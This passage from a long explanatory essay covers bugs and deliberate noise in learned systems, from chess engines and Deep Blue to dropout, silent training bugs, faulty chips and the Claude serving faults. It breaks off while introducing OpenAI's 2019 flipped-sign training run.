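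Ravensloft described a similar puzzle in *Good bugs*. A bonus of ten pawns, meant only to make the engine search a promising move first, had also been included in its score for the position. Without the bug, the engine searched about two half-moves less deeply. One poster thought the engine had adapted to the bug and advised re-checking every related feature. Another pointed out that an engine that scored every position as zero would also search deeper but play terribly. Ravensloft could not settle the matter by playing games, because the engine could not manage its time.

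Kreuzer found a sign of the same dependence in SlowChess. He had measured a gain of 14 Elo from a feature that recognises tactical threats, and after the repair he wondered whether the feature had helped only because the move records were broken. Testing this directly would mean fixing the bug, retuning everything that might depend on it, and playing the old and new versions against each other. That takes far more games than most hobbyists can run.

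Robocode is a game in which people program simulated tanks to fight each other. Its players use the term *Performance Enhancing Bug*, which RoboWiki describes as code that does not work as intended but whose repair lowers the robot's performance, usually its rating in the game's league. A robot called Shadow lost at least 30 ranking points when its author corrected a bug in a new targeting feature. In May 2009 another robot, Diamond, gained 0.4% in average score when its author restored a bug in the timer for random changes of direction. RoboWiki does not explain why that helped, but an erratic target may be harder to hit.

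A third example comes from NanoBots, robots whose code must fit within a very small size limit. Some of them score better without a standard instruction that normally makes the gun more accurate. Leaving the instruction out on purpose is a design choice, so it counts as a bug only in a loose sense.

RoboWiki suggests three remedies. The programmer can leave the bug in, which gives the best score for now, but the robot's erratic behaviour may make it impossible to tune later. Another option is to fix the bug and accept the lower score. RoboWiki's preferred remedy is to work out why the bug helps, produce the same effect on purpose in correct code, and then retune, though sometimes nobody can work out why the bug helps. In Swafford's thread, one engine author argued that bugs should always be fixed, even if the engine loses Elo, because an engine with fewer bugs will be stronger in the long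 run.

Stockfish is partly a learned system. Since 2020 it has used a small neural network to score positions, while code that people wrote still controls the search. The 2026 fix in the table repaired a bug in the inputs that this code gave the network. When a pawn reached the far end of the board and became another piece, the code briefly included threats from a pawn on that last rank, where no pawn can stand. The weights for those impossible inputs held random values left over from training. After a rare type of capture, a false input could also stay in place.

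The bug had been there ever since the developers added threats to the network's inputs, and removing it made no difference that the tests could detect. The developer who fixed it expected the network's file to shrink by about 15%, because the useless weights could be set to zero once the false inputs were gone. This fix left the useful weights unchanged, but if a network had learned to rely on a faulty input, correcting the code could make it play worse until it was retrained.

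### Deep Blue's random move

The most famous bug in chess supposedly helped Deep Blue by misleading the world champion, Garry Kasparov, during their six-game match in May 1997. On move 44 of the first game, Deep Blue made a baffling rook move in an already lost position, and Kasparov won immediately afterwards. According to the story, he took the move as a sign of very deep calculation and lost his nerve. He resigned the second game in a position he might have drawn, drew the next three, and lost the sixth game and the match.

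The story became popular after Murray Campbell told it to the statistician Nate Silver for Silver's 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*. According to NBC News' *Glitch may have helped supercomputer beat chess champ in historic match*, a bug that the engineers thought they had fixed made Deep Blue choose a move at random when it was cornered. MacSurfer quotes Campbell as saying only that the bug "may have made Kasparov misunderstand the capabilities of Deep Blue".

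Another of Deep Blue's builders, Feng-hsiung Hsu, had described the bug in his own book years earlier, and a poster quoted the passages in a forum argument with Hyatt. By Hsu's account, the bug involved the machine's time management and had already made a smaller version of Deep Blue needlessly lose a pawn in a training game. In the first game against Kasparov, Deep Blue had selected a different rook move, one that would have prolonged the game. A colleague fixed the bug that night. In *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, Hyatt at first dismissed the idea of a random move as nonsense. He then accepted that the bug was real but still called its supposed effect on Kasparov idle speculation.

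The bug is therefore well documented, and it made Deep Blue play worse. Its effect on Kasparov is much less certain. According to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston series, he spent the evening puzzling over the move and decided, with the help of his own chess computer, that Deep Blue had seen a long losing sequence. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* treats the link between the bug and the result as speculation. One poster in Hyatt's thread had always understood that two moves in the second game unsettled Kasparov, and the bug was gone by then.

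Some retellings confuse the two games. Finley attributes to the bug a move that a grandmaster had praised as a refined way of "defending while ahead", but that description does not fit the bug's move, which was played in a lost position in the first game. UALR Public Radio (2014) wrongly describes the match as a best of five and says that Kasparov forfeited a game.

If Kasparov did see depth in a random move, the mistake was easy to make. In his oral history, Campbell recalls that his own team often took a strange move by Deep Blue for a bug, and then found after a long investigation that every other move would have lost or left it much worse off.

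## Random behaviour that helps a group solve a problem

Deep Blue's random move could only have helped by misleading an opponent. Random moves can also help directly, by freeing a system stuck at a local optimum. Shirado and Christakis (2017) tested this in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, where groups of people solved a puzzle together with programs that sometimes acted at random. The randomness was deliberate, so it was not a bug in the sense used here, but it did make the programs play badly at times, as a bug might.

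### The colouring game

The puzzle is a network of 20 positions, with links between some of them. The player at each position picks green, orange or purple and can change colour at any time. The group succeeds when no two linked players have the same colour. Players see only their own colour and those of their direct neighbours, so someone with no conflicts can't tell whether conflicts remain elsewhere. Each person received $2 for taking part and up to $3 more for a fast solution, but no bonus if the group took longer than five minutes.

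Each network had between 6 and 13,824 solutions. The researchers built the networks by adding positions one at a time, with new positions more likely to be linked to those that already had many links, so a few players had many neighbours and most had few. In earlier experiments with the same game, Kearns, Suri and Montfort found networks of this kind harder to solve than ones based on rings (*An experimental study of the coloring problem on human subject networks*, 2006).

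In most sessions, three bots (programs) replaced three of the people. Every 1.5 seconds, a bot switched to the colour least common among its neighbours, unless it already had that colour. This is a greedy rule, which means it always makes the best immediate move. Some bots always followed it, while others ignored it 10% or 30% of the time and picked one of the three colours at random. A random pick matches the greedy choice a third of the time, so a bot that picked at random 10% of the time departed from the rule in about one decision in 15, or once every 22 seconds. The researchers placed the bots at the best-connected positions, at the least-connected ones or at random. The main experiment involved 4,000 people and 230 sessions.

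### Which bots helped

Human-only groups solved 20 of 30 games, with a median time of 232.4 seconds. Groups with three bots with 10% noise at the best-connected positions solved 17 of 20, and their median time was 55.6% lower, at 103.1 seconds. Both medians count unsolved games as 300 seconds. The paper's supplement, *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments SI*, gives the results for every combination.

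| Position of the bots | No noise | 10% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best connected | 12 of 20 solved, 170.6 s | 17 of 20 solved, 103.1 s | 10 of 20 solved, 298.1 s |
| Random | 9 of 20 solved, 300 s | 11 of 20 solved, 269.1 s | 10 of 20 solved, 297.3 s |
| Least connected | 10 of 20 solved, 267.2 s | 13 of 20 solved, 159.3 s | 14 of 20 solved, 70.6 s |

Only one of the nine combinations was clearly better than people alone. In seven of the other eight, the groups solved a smaller share of their games than the all-human groups did, although each of those differences could be due to chance. Groups with noisy bots at the edge of the network had the lowest median time in the table, 70.6 seconds. They solved 12 of their 20 games within 90 seconds but never solved six, and their overall results did not differ significantly from those of the all-human groups.

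The benefit of the successful combination is also less certain than it appears from the headline figure. If the bots had no effect, a difference this large would still arise about 1.5% of the time. But there were nine comparisons, and even if the bots had no effect in any of them, the chance of at least one such result would be about 13%, assuming the comparisons were independent. Two other results make luck a less likely explanation. A test of all the groups together found differences that chance would produce only 2.4% of the time, and the 1.5% fell to 0.5% when the researchers allowed for how many solutions each network had. The benefit is probably real, but 20 games are too few to estimate its size precisely.

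The bots helped most in networks with few solutions. They did about as well as a method that needed far more information. In that method, the researchers worked out a full solution in advance and fixed three well-connected positions at their correct colours. Groups with these fixed positions solved 18 of 20 games, with a median time of 133.1 seconds.

### How a bad move frees a stuck group

A smaller network shows why a bad move can be useful. Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021) simulated a two-colour version of the game in *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents*. The smallest of their networks in which players can get stuck has six positions. Two central players, A and B, are neighbours, and each also has two outer neighbours with no other links.

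Suppose A and B are both red and all four outer players are blue. The only conflict is between A and B. If A switches to blue, it removes that conflict but creates two with outer players, so a greedy A stays red, and so does a greedy B. The outer players have no conflicts, so they have no reason to switch. The group is stuck at a local optimum with one conflict left.

Now suppose A switches to blue anyway. The number of conflicts rises from one to two. If A's outer neighbours respond before A switches back, each of them turns red, and the number falls to one and then to zero. The bad move helps only by giving other players a reason to make good moves that were not available before.

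With random starting colours and only greedy players, this network gets stuck with probability 29/120, or about 24%. If each player has a chance ρ of being someone who sometimes acts at random, the probability of staying stuck is about

29/120 × (1 − ρ)⁶,

because a random move by any of the six players can eventually free the group. With ρ at 15%, the share of bots in the Yale experiment, the result is about 9%.

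Shirado and Christakis saw the same trap in games between people, and some groups escaped because a player temporarily chose a colour that added conflicts. People did this about 4% of the time they had the chance. Bots with no noise, placed at the centre, reduced the number of conflicts but made the unresolvable ones last longer. Bots with 30% noise broke up unresolvable conflicts but created too many new ones. Bots with 10% noise reduced both the number of conflicts and the time the unresolvable ones lasted. They also led well-connected people to experiment more and people at the edge to experiment less, so conflicts between people with no direct link to a bot ended sooner too.

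Participants were less satisfied with their neighbours when bots were noisier, even though the group did better with a little noise. In a further 20 games, the researchers told players which of their neighbours were bots. The typical time rose from 103.1 to 153.4 seconds. This difference could be due to chance, but 20 games are too few to rule out a real slowdown.

### How far the result extends

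Later simulations support the mechanism and narrow the conditions for it. In Jones and colleagues' larger networks, players got stuck if there was too little randomness, and if there was too much, somebody was nearly always choosing a wrong colour. When each player had about 20 neighbours, random choices like the Yale bots' only hindered the group. In large networks with about two links per player, no amount of that randomness worked well. Players did much better when they chose at random only if they had a conflict and none of their neighbours had just changed colour. When nearly everyone followed this rule, almost every network reached a solution.

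Jones and Winkeler (2026), in *Counting Strict Gridlock on Graphs*, studied a related game in which everyone must agree on one colour. They proved that a group can't get stuck in disagreement if every player is linked to every other and each adopts the most common colour among the rest. Random moves in such a group could only delay agreement.

Random bots made no measurable difference in an experiment with a different task. In *Simple autonomous agents can enhance creative semantic discovery by human groups*, Ueshima, Jones and Christakis (2024) asked groups of 15 people to search for a hidden high-scoring word among 20,000 nouns, where words closer in meaning to the target usually scored more. Two added bots passed words between distant parts of the network. The random bots passed on a randomly chosen neighbour's word. Some groups did better when the bots instead passed on the word most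 similar to the others, mainly on easier versions of the task.

The simulations contained no people and did not repeat the colouring experiment. Two later works, *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) and *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), restate the 2017 finding but add no new evidence. The 2024 review also reports a contrasting result from another game, in which bots trained to imitate people made mixed groups perform worse than groups of only people or only bots.

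### Simulated annealing

Computer scientists had used random bad moves to escape local optima long before the Yale experiment. The best-known method is simulated annealing, which Scott Kirkpatrick, Daniel Gelatt and Mario Vecchi described in 1983. Its name comes from metalworking, where annealing means heating a metal and letting it cool slowly.

The method tries to make some quantity E as small as possible, such as the number of colour conflicts. At each step, the program proposes a random change. If the change lowers E or leaves it the same, the program accepts it. If the change would raise E by ΔE, the program accepts it with probability

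exp(−ΔE/T),

where T is an adjustable number called the temperature.

In the six-player example, A's switch to blue adds one conflict, so ΔE is 1. The program accepts that move with probability exp(−1), or about 37%, at T = 1, and with probability exp(−5), or about 0.7%, at T = 0.2. It is less likely to accept worse moves. A change that adds three conflicts has about a 5% chance of being accepted at T = 1, but only about three chances in ten million at T = 0.2.

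An annealing run starts at a high temperature, where the program accepts many changes that make the solution worse, and gradually lowers the temperature until the program accepts almost only improvements. Cooling too fast leaves the program stuck at a poor local optimum, and cooling too slowly wastes time. Annealing sometimes keeps a worse version because it may lead to a better one, whereas the search through random program edits described earlier discards every version that fails its tests.

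The bots' noise was cruder, because it stayed at the same level throughout and their random picks ignored how many conflicts they would create. Jones and colleagues point out that a group whose members see only their neighbours has no shared temperature to lower. Their selective rule partly makes up for this, because players stop acting at random once their own conflicts are gone.

### Deliberate noise in neural-network training

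Programs that train neural networks also contain deliberate randomness. They set the starting weights at random because parts of a network with identical starting weights and connections would receive identical corrections and remain copies of each other. They also choose the examples in each batch at random. The slopes from one batch differ from the slopes over all the data, but the differences average out to zero. Programs use batches mainly because each step then takes much less computation than going through all the data, but the noise can also move the weights out of some poor settings.

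Dropout is a more drastic kind of noise. A neural network consists of many units, each of which combines several numbers into one and passes the result on. At each training step, dropout switches off randomly chosen units by setting their outputs to zero. If the chance of switching off a unit is p, the program usually divides the outputs of the remaining units by 1 − p to keep the average output the same. For p = 0.5, a unit that would have produced 2 produces either 0 or 4, which averages 2. After training, all units stay on.

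Dropout is meant mainly to prevent overfitting, rather than to escape local optima. An overfitted network has learned accidental details of its training examples and does worse on new ones. This can happen when units come to depend on each other's particular mistakes, rather as the chess engines' settings had adapted to a bug. With dropout, any of the other units may be missing, so each unit has to learn something useful in many combinations.

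Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced the method in 2012. On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits that the network had not seen during training, the best published result for an ordinary network of the kind they used was 160 errors. Switching off half of the internal units during training reduced this to about 130. Hiding a random 20% of each image's pixels as well reduced it to about 110.

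Dropout is less important in large language models. Early ones commonly used it at a rate of 10%, but developers have since often left it out of pre-training. Google's PaLM, from 2022, used no dropout in pre-training and a rate of 10% in most of its later training on smaller datasets. A model that sees most of its training text only once has little opportunity to memorise accidental patterns, so dropout mostly slows learning and wastes computing, though it can clearly improve other training runs. Current practice is hard to establish because companies seldom publish such settings for their newest models.

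### Why an unplanned bug is different

All these methods keep the noise small enough that it doesn't wipe out progress, and they use feedback to preserve what has been gained. In the colouring game, the people and the greedy part of each bot's rule kept removing conflicts, and the game stopped as soon as none were left. If it had continued, one of the three 10%-noise bots would have changed colour about every 7.5 seconds, probably creating a new conflict. Annealing avoids this problem by reducing the noise over time, while dropout is switched off when training ends.

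The noise also has no preferred direction. Suppose a training program makes an error of 0.01 in some weight at each of 10,000 steps. The errors typically add up to about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1 if they are equally likely to be positive or negative, but to 100 if they all have the same sign. Later steps may correct some of either total, but a bug that repeats the same error at every step continually counteracts the correction.

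Finally, people chose the noise and tested whether it worked, and even then Shirado and Christakis found a clear benefit in only one of nine combinations. In *Occasional errors can benefit coordination*, a commentary on the experiment, Gächter (2017) points to games in which random mistakes lead to worse results. In one such game, two hunters can catch a stag only if both pursue it, and a hunter who tries alone gets nothing. Either can catch a rabbit alone. In models where players occasionally make mistakes, groups tend to end up hunting rabbits, which is safer but yields less.

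A bug could easily have made the Yale bots harmful instead of useful. If a fault had made each bot pick a colour at the start and never change it, the bots would have introduced a constant error rather than noise. According to the supplement, fixing three positions at randomly assigned colours made such networks impossible to solve in 62% of simulations.

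## Bugs in the programs that train and run neural networks

In *How Do Injected Bugs Affect Deep Learning?*, Jia, Zhong and colleagues planted 1,832 bugs, one at a time, in the software behind a small neural network. More than half of the faulty programs finished training without any sign of trouble, and most of the networks they produced were about as accurate as usual. Worse networks might be expected, because a bug that repeats the same error at every training step works against the corrections that training makes.

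### What the planted bugs did

Jia and colleagues used three versions of a program that trains a neural network to label film reviews as positive or negative. Each version was built on a different library, or collection of ready-made code. The network learned from 5,331 examples of each kind of review. An automatic tool planted bugs in the programs and the libraries, always in lines that the computer ran. The bugs resembled typing mistakes, such as a minus for a plus, "equal" changed to "not equal", or a number that is one too high.

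The experiment dates from about 2021. The network was tiny by current standards and took between one minute and half an hour to train, which is why the researchers could train it so many times.

| Library | Bugs | Finished normally | Crashed | Hung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theano | 517 | 297 (57%) | 217 (42%) | 3 |
| TensorFlow | 461 | 266 (58%) | 195 (42%) | 0 |
| Keras | 854 | 538 (63%) | 315 (37%) | 1 |

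"Finished normally" means only that the program ran to the end and printed a result in the usual format. This is a looser standard than passing a test suite, so these figures can't be compared with the 36.8% of random edits that left ordinary programs passing their tests. One program that finished normally reported an accuracy of 884,543, when the highest possible value is 1. The bug had replaced a division with a multiplication in the code that calculates the score.

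The roughly 1,100 programs that finished typically produced networks about as accurate as the correct version's. When a bug had a conspicuous effect, it was usually a bad one. Fifty networks were unusually inaccurate and ten were unusually accurate. Training was unusually slow 66 times and unusually fast seven times.

The ten exceptions are weak evidence that bugs can help. Jia and colleagues examined one of them and found that its bug made the program take the wrong branch of a condition, but both branches returned the same empty value. That version's high score was luck, since its advantage disappeared when they trained it ten more times.

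In the TensorFlow version, bugs that changed how the program updates a stored value, for example by subtracting from a total instead of adding to it, appeared to make the results significantly more accurate than those of the correct code. But only eight programs with these bugs finished, and the same kind of bug significantly lowered accuracy in the Keras version. Seven kinds of bug in three versions make 21 comparisons. Even if none of the bugs had any effect, the chance of at least one "significant" improvement would be about 41%, assuming the comparisons were independent.

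Random variation between training runs can also hide the harm a bug does. The researchers trained most faulty versions only once, and they cite an earlier finding that identical training runs can differ by around 10% in accuracy. A bug that lowered accuracy by a point or two would go undetected, so "no significant difference" does not mean that a bug was harmless.

Whether a program finished normally depended heavily on the kind of bug. About 80% of the programs in which the bug increased a number by one finished normally, compared with 26% of those in which it reversed a check on whether an item was in a list. Reversed checks often triggered an error message or left something undefined, whereas a wrong number usually caused no error message. Wrong numbers were also among the bugs that lowered accuracy the most. One changed the size of each training step from 0.001 to 1.001, about a thousand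 times too large.

A bug could also make training faster without making the network more accurate. One bug switched on the signal to stop training, which cut the training time from 60 seconds to 6, but the network went through its examples about once instead of ten times.

### How training works around a fault

A training program can have a bug and still produce a good result, because training can adjust the weights to compensate. Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and must learn to multiply its input by 3, but a bug in the training program doubles every input before the network receives it. At w = 3 the output would be twice what it should be, so training brings w to 1.5, where the output is right and the loss is zero. If a programmer had written the 3 into the code by hand, the answers would have stayed double what they should be until somebody fixed the bug.

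The finished network depends on the bug. If someone removes the doubling without retraining, every output will be half of what it should be. The chess engines had the same problem, except that here the training program did the tuning.

The network can compensate fully because doubling a number loses no information. Other bugs do lose information, and one that Jia and colleagues planted removed nearly all of it. Training programs can discourage a network from becoming overconfident by softening the labels on their examples, so that a positive review counts as 0.95 instead of 1 and a negative one as 0.05 instead of 0. The setting that controls the softening was 0, meaning none, and the bug changed it to 1, the maximum. At that setting every label becomes 0.5, whether the review is positive or negative, and the network has nothing to learn from. Accuracy fell significantly.

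Many faults lie between these extremes. If a program silently drops part of every batch, the network still learns, but from fewer examples. It may end up slightly worse, and nobody will know unless they compare it with a network trained by the correct program.

Bugs can also give training the wrong slope. PyTorch, the most popular library for such programs, adds each new slope to a running total, which the programmer has to reset before the next step with the instruction zero_grad(). Without the reset, every step follows the sum of all the slopes since training began. Hong, Sun and colleagues, in *Investigating and Detecting Silent Bugs in PyTorch Programs*, use a missing reset as an example of a bug that gives no error message.

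The effect is easy to calculate for a single weight. Suppose w starts at 0, its best value is 3, the loss is (w − 3)²/2 and the step size is 0.1. The slope of the loss is then w − 3.

| Steps taken | w with the reset | w without the reset |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.57 |
| 9 | 1.84 | 6.01 |
| 20 | 2.64 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 2.98 | 5.88 |

The correct program approaches 3 steadily. The faulty one gets there much faster, overshoots, and then swings between about 0 and 6 for as long as training continues. If the two were compared after only four steps, the faulty program would look better.

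A real network has far more weights and a noisier loss, so the swings are harder to recognise. Hong and colleagues point out that a developer might respond to the poor results by improving the training data. If the results then get better, the developer will probably conclude that the data was the problem and leave the bug in place.

### Finding bugs that give no error message

A silent bug is one that causes no crash or error message. Hong and colleagues searched 14,523 posts on the official PyTorch forum and confirmed 365 silent bugs. About four out of five produced an odd result, such as a loss that stopped falling or a network that gave the same answer to every question. Most of the others slowed the program or had miscellaneous symptoms. Even people with more than a year's experience asked about simple mistakes.

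The fault may also be in the library, where its users are unlikely to look. For *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) reviewed 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras and found 77 reproducible silent bugs. In one case, a user trained a toy network to 100% accuracy, saved it, and got 50% after reloading it.

Tambon and colleagues attribute this drop to altered weights, but the printed output shows that the loss was still zero after loading. When there are two possible answers, a network that gets half its predictions wrong must have an average loss of at least 0.35. More likely, the library restored the right weights but then miscounted the correct answers, and researchers who were studying silent bugs mistook this measurement error for a fault in the network.

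Both collections contain only bugs that somebody noticed and reported, so neither shows how many remain undiscovered. Jia and colleagues avoided this bias in their experiment because they knew where every bug was.

Hong and colleagues also built a tool that looks for common patterns, such as missing or misplaced instructions. On 213 pieces of code from the forum, it found 85.3% of the silent bugs, and 92.4% of its warnings were correct. A general-purpose bug detector found 1.5%. The new tool had an advantage because its rules came from other posts on the same forum.

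TrainCheck, which Yuxuan Jiang and colleagues at the University of Michigan presented in 2025, monitors training as it happens. It infers rules that hold in all of a set of correct runs, for instance that copies of the same weight on different chips stay equal, and then reports any new run that breaks one. The researchers recreated 20 silent errors from real projects, and TrainCheck caught 18 of them within a single training step. It also found six previously unknown bugs in popular libraries. The method can find bugs without judging whether a network is worse than it should be, which is hard to do without a correct version for comparison.

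### Chips that miscalculate

Faulty hardware can have the same effect as a silent bug. In *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware*, Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani (2023) describe a training run at the AI company Adept that suddenly produced a "not a number" value, the result of an impossible calculation. They restarted it with settings that should make every run produce identical numbers, but the failure came at a different step each time, and in one run the loss changed slightly with no error message. They then ran the same job separately on every machine. Within 1,000 seconds, one machine produced a different result from the others. After they replaced that machine, training ran for weeks without the problem.

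Large training runs keep copies of the weights on many machines, so comparing the copies reveals some of these errors. The comparison doesn't reveal an error that a machine makes before the machines add up their slopes, because they then all receive the same wrong total. Elsen and colleagues thought a tiny error would disappear in the ordinary noise of training and a large one could wreck the run.

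In 2025 Jeffrey Ma, Hengzhi Pei and colleagues measured how silent corruption affects the training of language models, using machines that Amazon's cloud service had withdrawn because of such faults. The errors usually changed the gradients only a little, but the weights still drifted away from those that healthy machines produced, and some runs had sudden jumps in the loss. Meta reported in 2024 that it had traced only six of 419 unexpected interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training its Llama 3 models. That count excludes errors that did not interrupt training.

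### When unadvertised details do the work

Departures from a written plan sometimes make a learned system work. Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed this in 2020 in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, which compares two reinforcement learning methods. Both limit how much the policy can change in one step. The older method, TRPO, calculates an explicit limit. The newer one, PPO, uses a simpler rule called clipping, which removes the incentive to make an action much more or less likely than it was before the update. PPO usually earned more reward, and people attributed this to clipping.

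But the standard PPO program contained several small additions that its published description barely mentioned or left out. For example, it rescaled the rewards, shrank the training steps over time and chose the starting weights in a particular way. Engstrom and colleagues wrote a version of PPO without these additions and a version of TRPO with them, then trained both to control simulated walking robots. Most of PPO's advantage over TRPO came from the additions, and much less came from the clipping.

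The additions were deliberate, so they are not bugs in the sense used here. However, someone who checked the program against the published algorithm would have counted them as discrepancies. Removing them, or writing the program from the published description alone, would have produced a system that earned less reward.

Bugs can be harder to find in reinforcement learning than in ordinary software, where a mismatch between the program and its specification is a good reason to suspect a fault. The specification of a reinforcement learning algorithm may leave out many of the details that matter, and a programmer may not know which ones they are until someone removes them from the program one by one.

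### The NetHack agent and the full moon

A learned system can also do worse when none of its code has changed. In 2024 Bartłomiej Cupiał and Maciej Wołczyk were working with a neural network that played NetHack, a dungeon game from the 1980s. The network usually scored about 5,000 points, but one day it scored about 3,000.

They assumed they had introduced a bug. They undid their recent changes, restored older versions of the supporting software and tried another computer, but the score stayed low. Then Jens Tuyls, who had trained the network, said there was probably a full moon.

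NetHack reads the date from the computer's clock. When the moon is full, it displays a message, gives the player slightly better luck and changes how a few creatures behave. Human players generally benefit, but the network had learned to play under ordinary conditions and played worse. The cause may have been the unfamiliar message or a change in how the game played.

None of the programs contained a bug, because NetHack's developers wrote the full-moon rule on purpose. The score is also a poor measure of how well the network was playing. According to *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced a version of the game for AI research, experts can win while deliberately keeping their score low. Winning scores range from the low hundreds of thousands to tens of millions. The network was far from winning even at 5,000 points, so the 40% drop in score is not necessarily a 40% drop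 in skill.

### Three faults in the software that serves Claude

The NetHack network got worse because of the conditions it ran in, while its weights stayed the same. A similar problem affected Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, on a much larger scale in August and early September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a wave of complaints to three bugs in the software that runs the models. The company runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and each needs its own version of that software.

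The most widespread fault sent requests to the wrong servers. From 5 August, some ordinary requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens, and received worse answers. Anthropic does not explain why those servers did worse on short inputs. The fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but on 29 August a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers made it much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to the model.

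About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others, because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server. On Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, the fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic began installing a fix on 4 September.

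A separate fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on its servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. An optimisation meant to save time then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and programmers might find obvious syntax errors in code the model wrote for them. The fault affected two Opus models for three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September. It does not give the share of requests affected, saying only that a small subset of users might have seen such an answer.

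### The bug that an earlier repair had hidden

The third fault involved two bugs, one of which hid the other. For each token, the program discards the least likely candidates, and Claude then picks from the rest by weighted random choice. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its TPU software sometimes discarded the most likely token as well. The cause was a rounding mismatch that arose because the model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some of the steps to more precise 32-bit numbers.

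As a simplified example, suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.5025, which rounds to about 0.5039 in the 16-bit format. If one part of the program uses the rounded value as the highest probability, and another part keeps only tokens whose unrounded probability is at least that high, the program discards the most probable token.

Anthropic's engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when they rewrote this part of the program to handle the rounding properly. They thought the workaround was no longer necessary, but it had also been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler. To save time, the program found the most likely tokens with an approximate method. This method was supposed to be inaccurate only about unlikely tokens, but it returned completely wrong results for some combinations of model and workload.

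The repair was correct but made Claude's answers worse, just as fixing one of two bugs that cancel each other out can make an ordinary program worse. The deeper bug was unusually hard to catch because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools.

Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes that it affected some requests to Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, though its engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. The company does not say what share of all requests was affected. It replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which is slightly slower. It also warned that some customers might need to readjust their settings for discarding unlikely tokens, because the corrected program selects tokens slightly differently.

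### Why the tests missed the faults and users found them

Anthropic tests its models on benchmarks, checks some answers by hand and tries each change on a small group first. The benchmarks did not show the problems that users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. For example, the rest of an answer can still be good after a stray Thai word. This recovery reduces the harm to users but also makes a fault harder to detect.

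The small share of affected requests also made detection harder. Suppose a model normally solves 80% of the problems in a benchmark but only 40% when a request goes to the wrong server. If that happens to 0.8% of requests, the average score falls by about 0.3 percentage points, well within the margin of error of about 3.5 points for a benchmark with 500 problems. If it happens to 16% of requests, the average falls by 6.4 points. A test of that size would probably show this drop, but only if someone ran it on the affected servers at the time. Anthropic said afterwards that it would test its live systems continuously.

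The users' complaints were confusing too, because the three faults had different symptoms and affected different models at different times. One person might see garbled text while another noticed nothing. Privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the routine server change made that day.

Users' reports nevertheless led Anthropic to the bugs. Complaints began in early August, but the company began investigating only late that month, when they had become too frequent and persistent to dismiss as normal variation. In a notice dated 9 September in *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked the community for detailed reports that helped isolate the bugs. Some users had suspected the company of making Claude worse on purpose to save computing power, which Anthropic denied. In *Anthropic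 status*, Willison (2025) noted that the company had already reported other bugs that affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. That roughly matches the three days in which those models produced stray tokens.

All three faults were in the software that runs Claude, so Anthropic did not have to retrain anything. After it corrected or withdrew the faulty code, the same weights produced normal answers again.

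### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Users complained again the following spring, this time mainly about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) attributes the complaints to three changes, only one of which contained a bug. All three were in the products built around the models, and customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected.

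Two of the changes did what Anthropic intended but had worse results than it expected. On 4 March, the company reduced how much Claude reasons by default before it answers, because long pauses had made the program appear frozen. Answers came faster, but users found them less intelligent, and the company reversed the change in April. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, after several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. Following complaints, the engineers ran broader tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and they removed the instruction four days after adding it. By the definition used here, these were design mistakes rather than bugs, but their effects resembled those of a bug, and the usual tests missed the harm just as easily.

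One bug in Claude Code came from an attempt to make the tool cheaper to use. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that Claude can refer back to why it made a particular edit. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away, but the faulty code cleared it again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users noticed that it had become forgetful and repetitive. The bug also defeated the purpose of the change, because each deletion altered the stored conversation and forced the system to process more of it again. Anthropic thinks this is why some customers used up their allowances faster than expected.

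The bug had passed reviews by people and programs, several kinds of automated test, and trial use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. Afterwards, it asked two of its models to review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant parts of the program, but Opus 4.6 did not.

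## The flipped sign in OpenAI's 2019 training run

Most of the bugs described so far made a system somewhat worse or had no detectable effect. In 2019 a bug at OpenAI reversed the goal of a training run without otherwise disrupting it. The finished model wrote fluent text of the kind its developers had told people to reject. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the incident in one paragraph near the end.

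### What OpenAI was training

The model was GPT-2, a language model with 774 million weights, which is small by current standards. In one task, it received a passage of 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote the next 24. The researchers wanted these continuations to be positive and happy. They had no formula for that, so they hired people to pick the best of four continuations at a time. They trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each continuation a score. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-2, the policy, so that its continuations would score higher.

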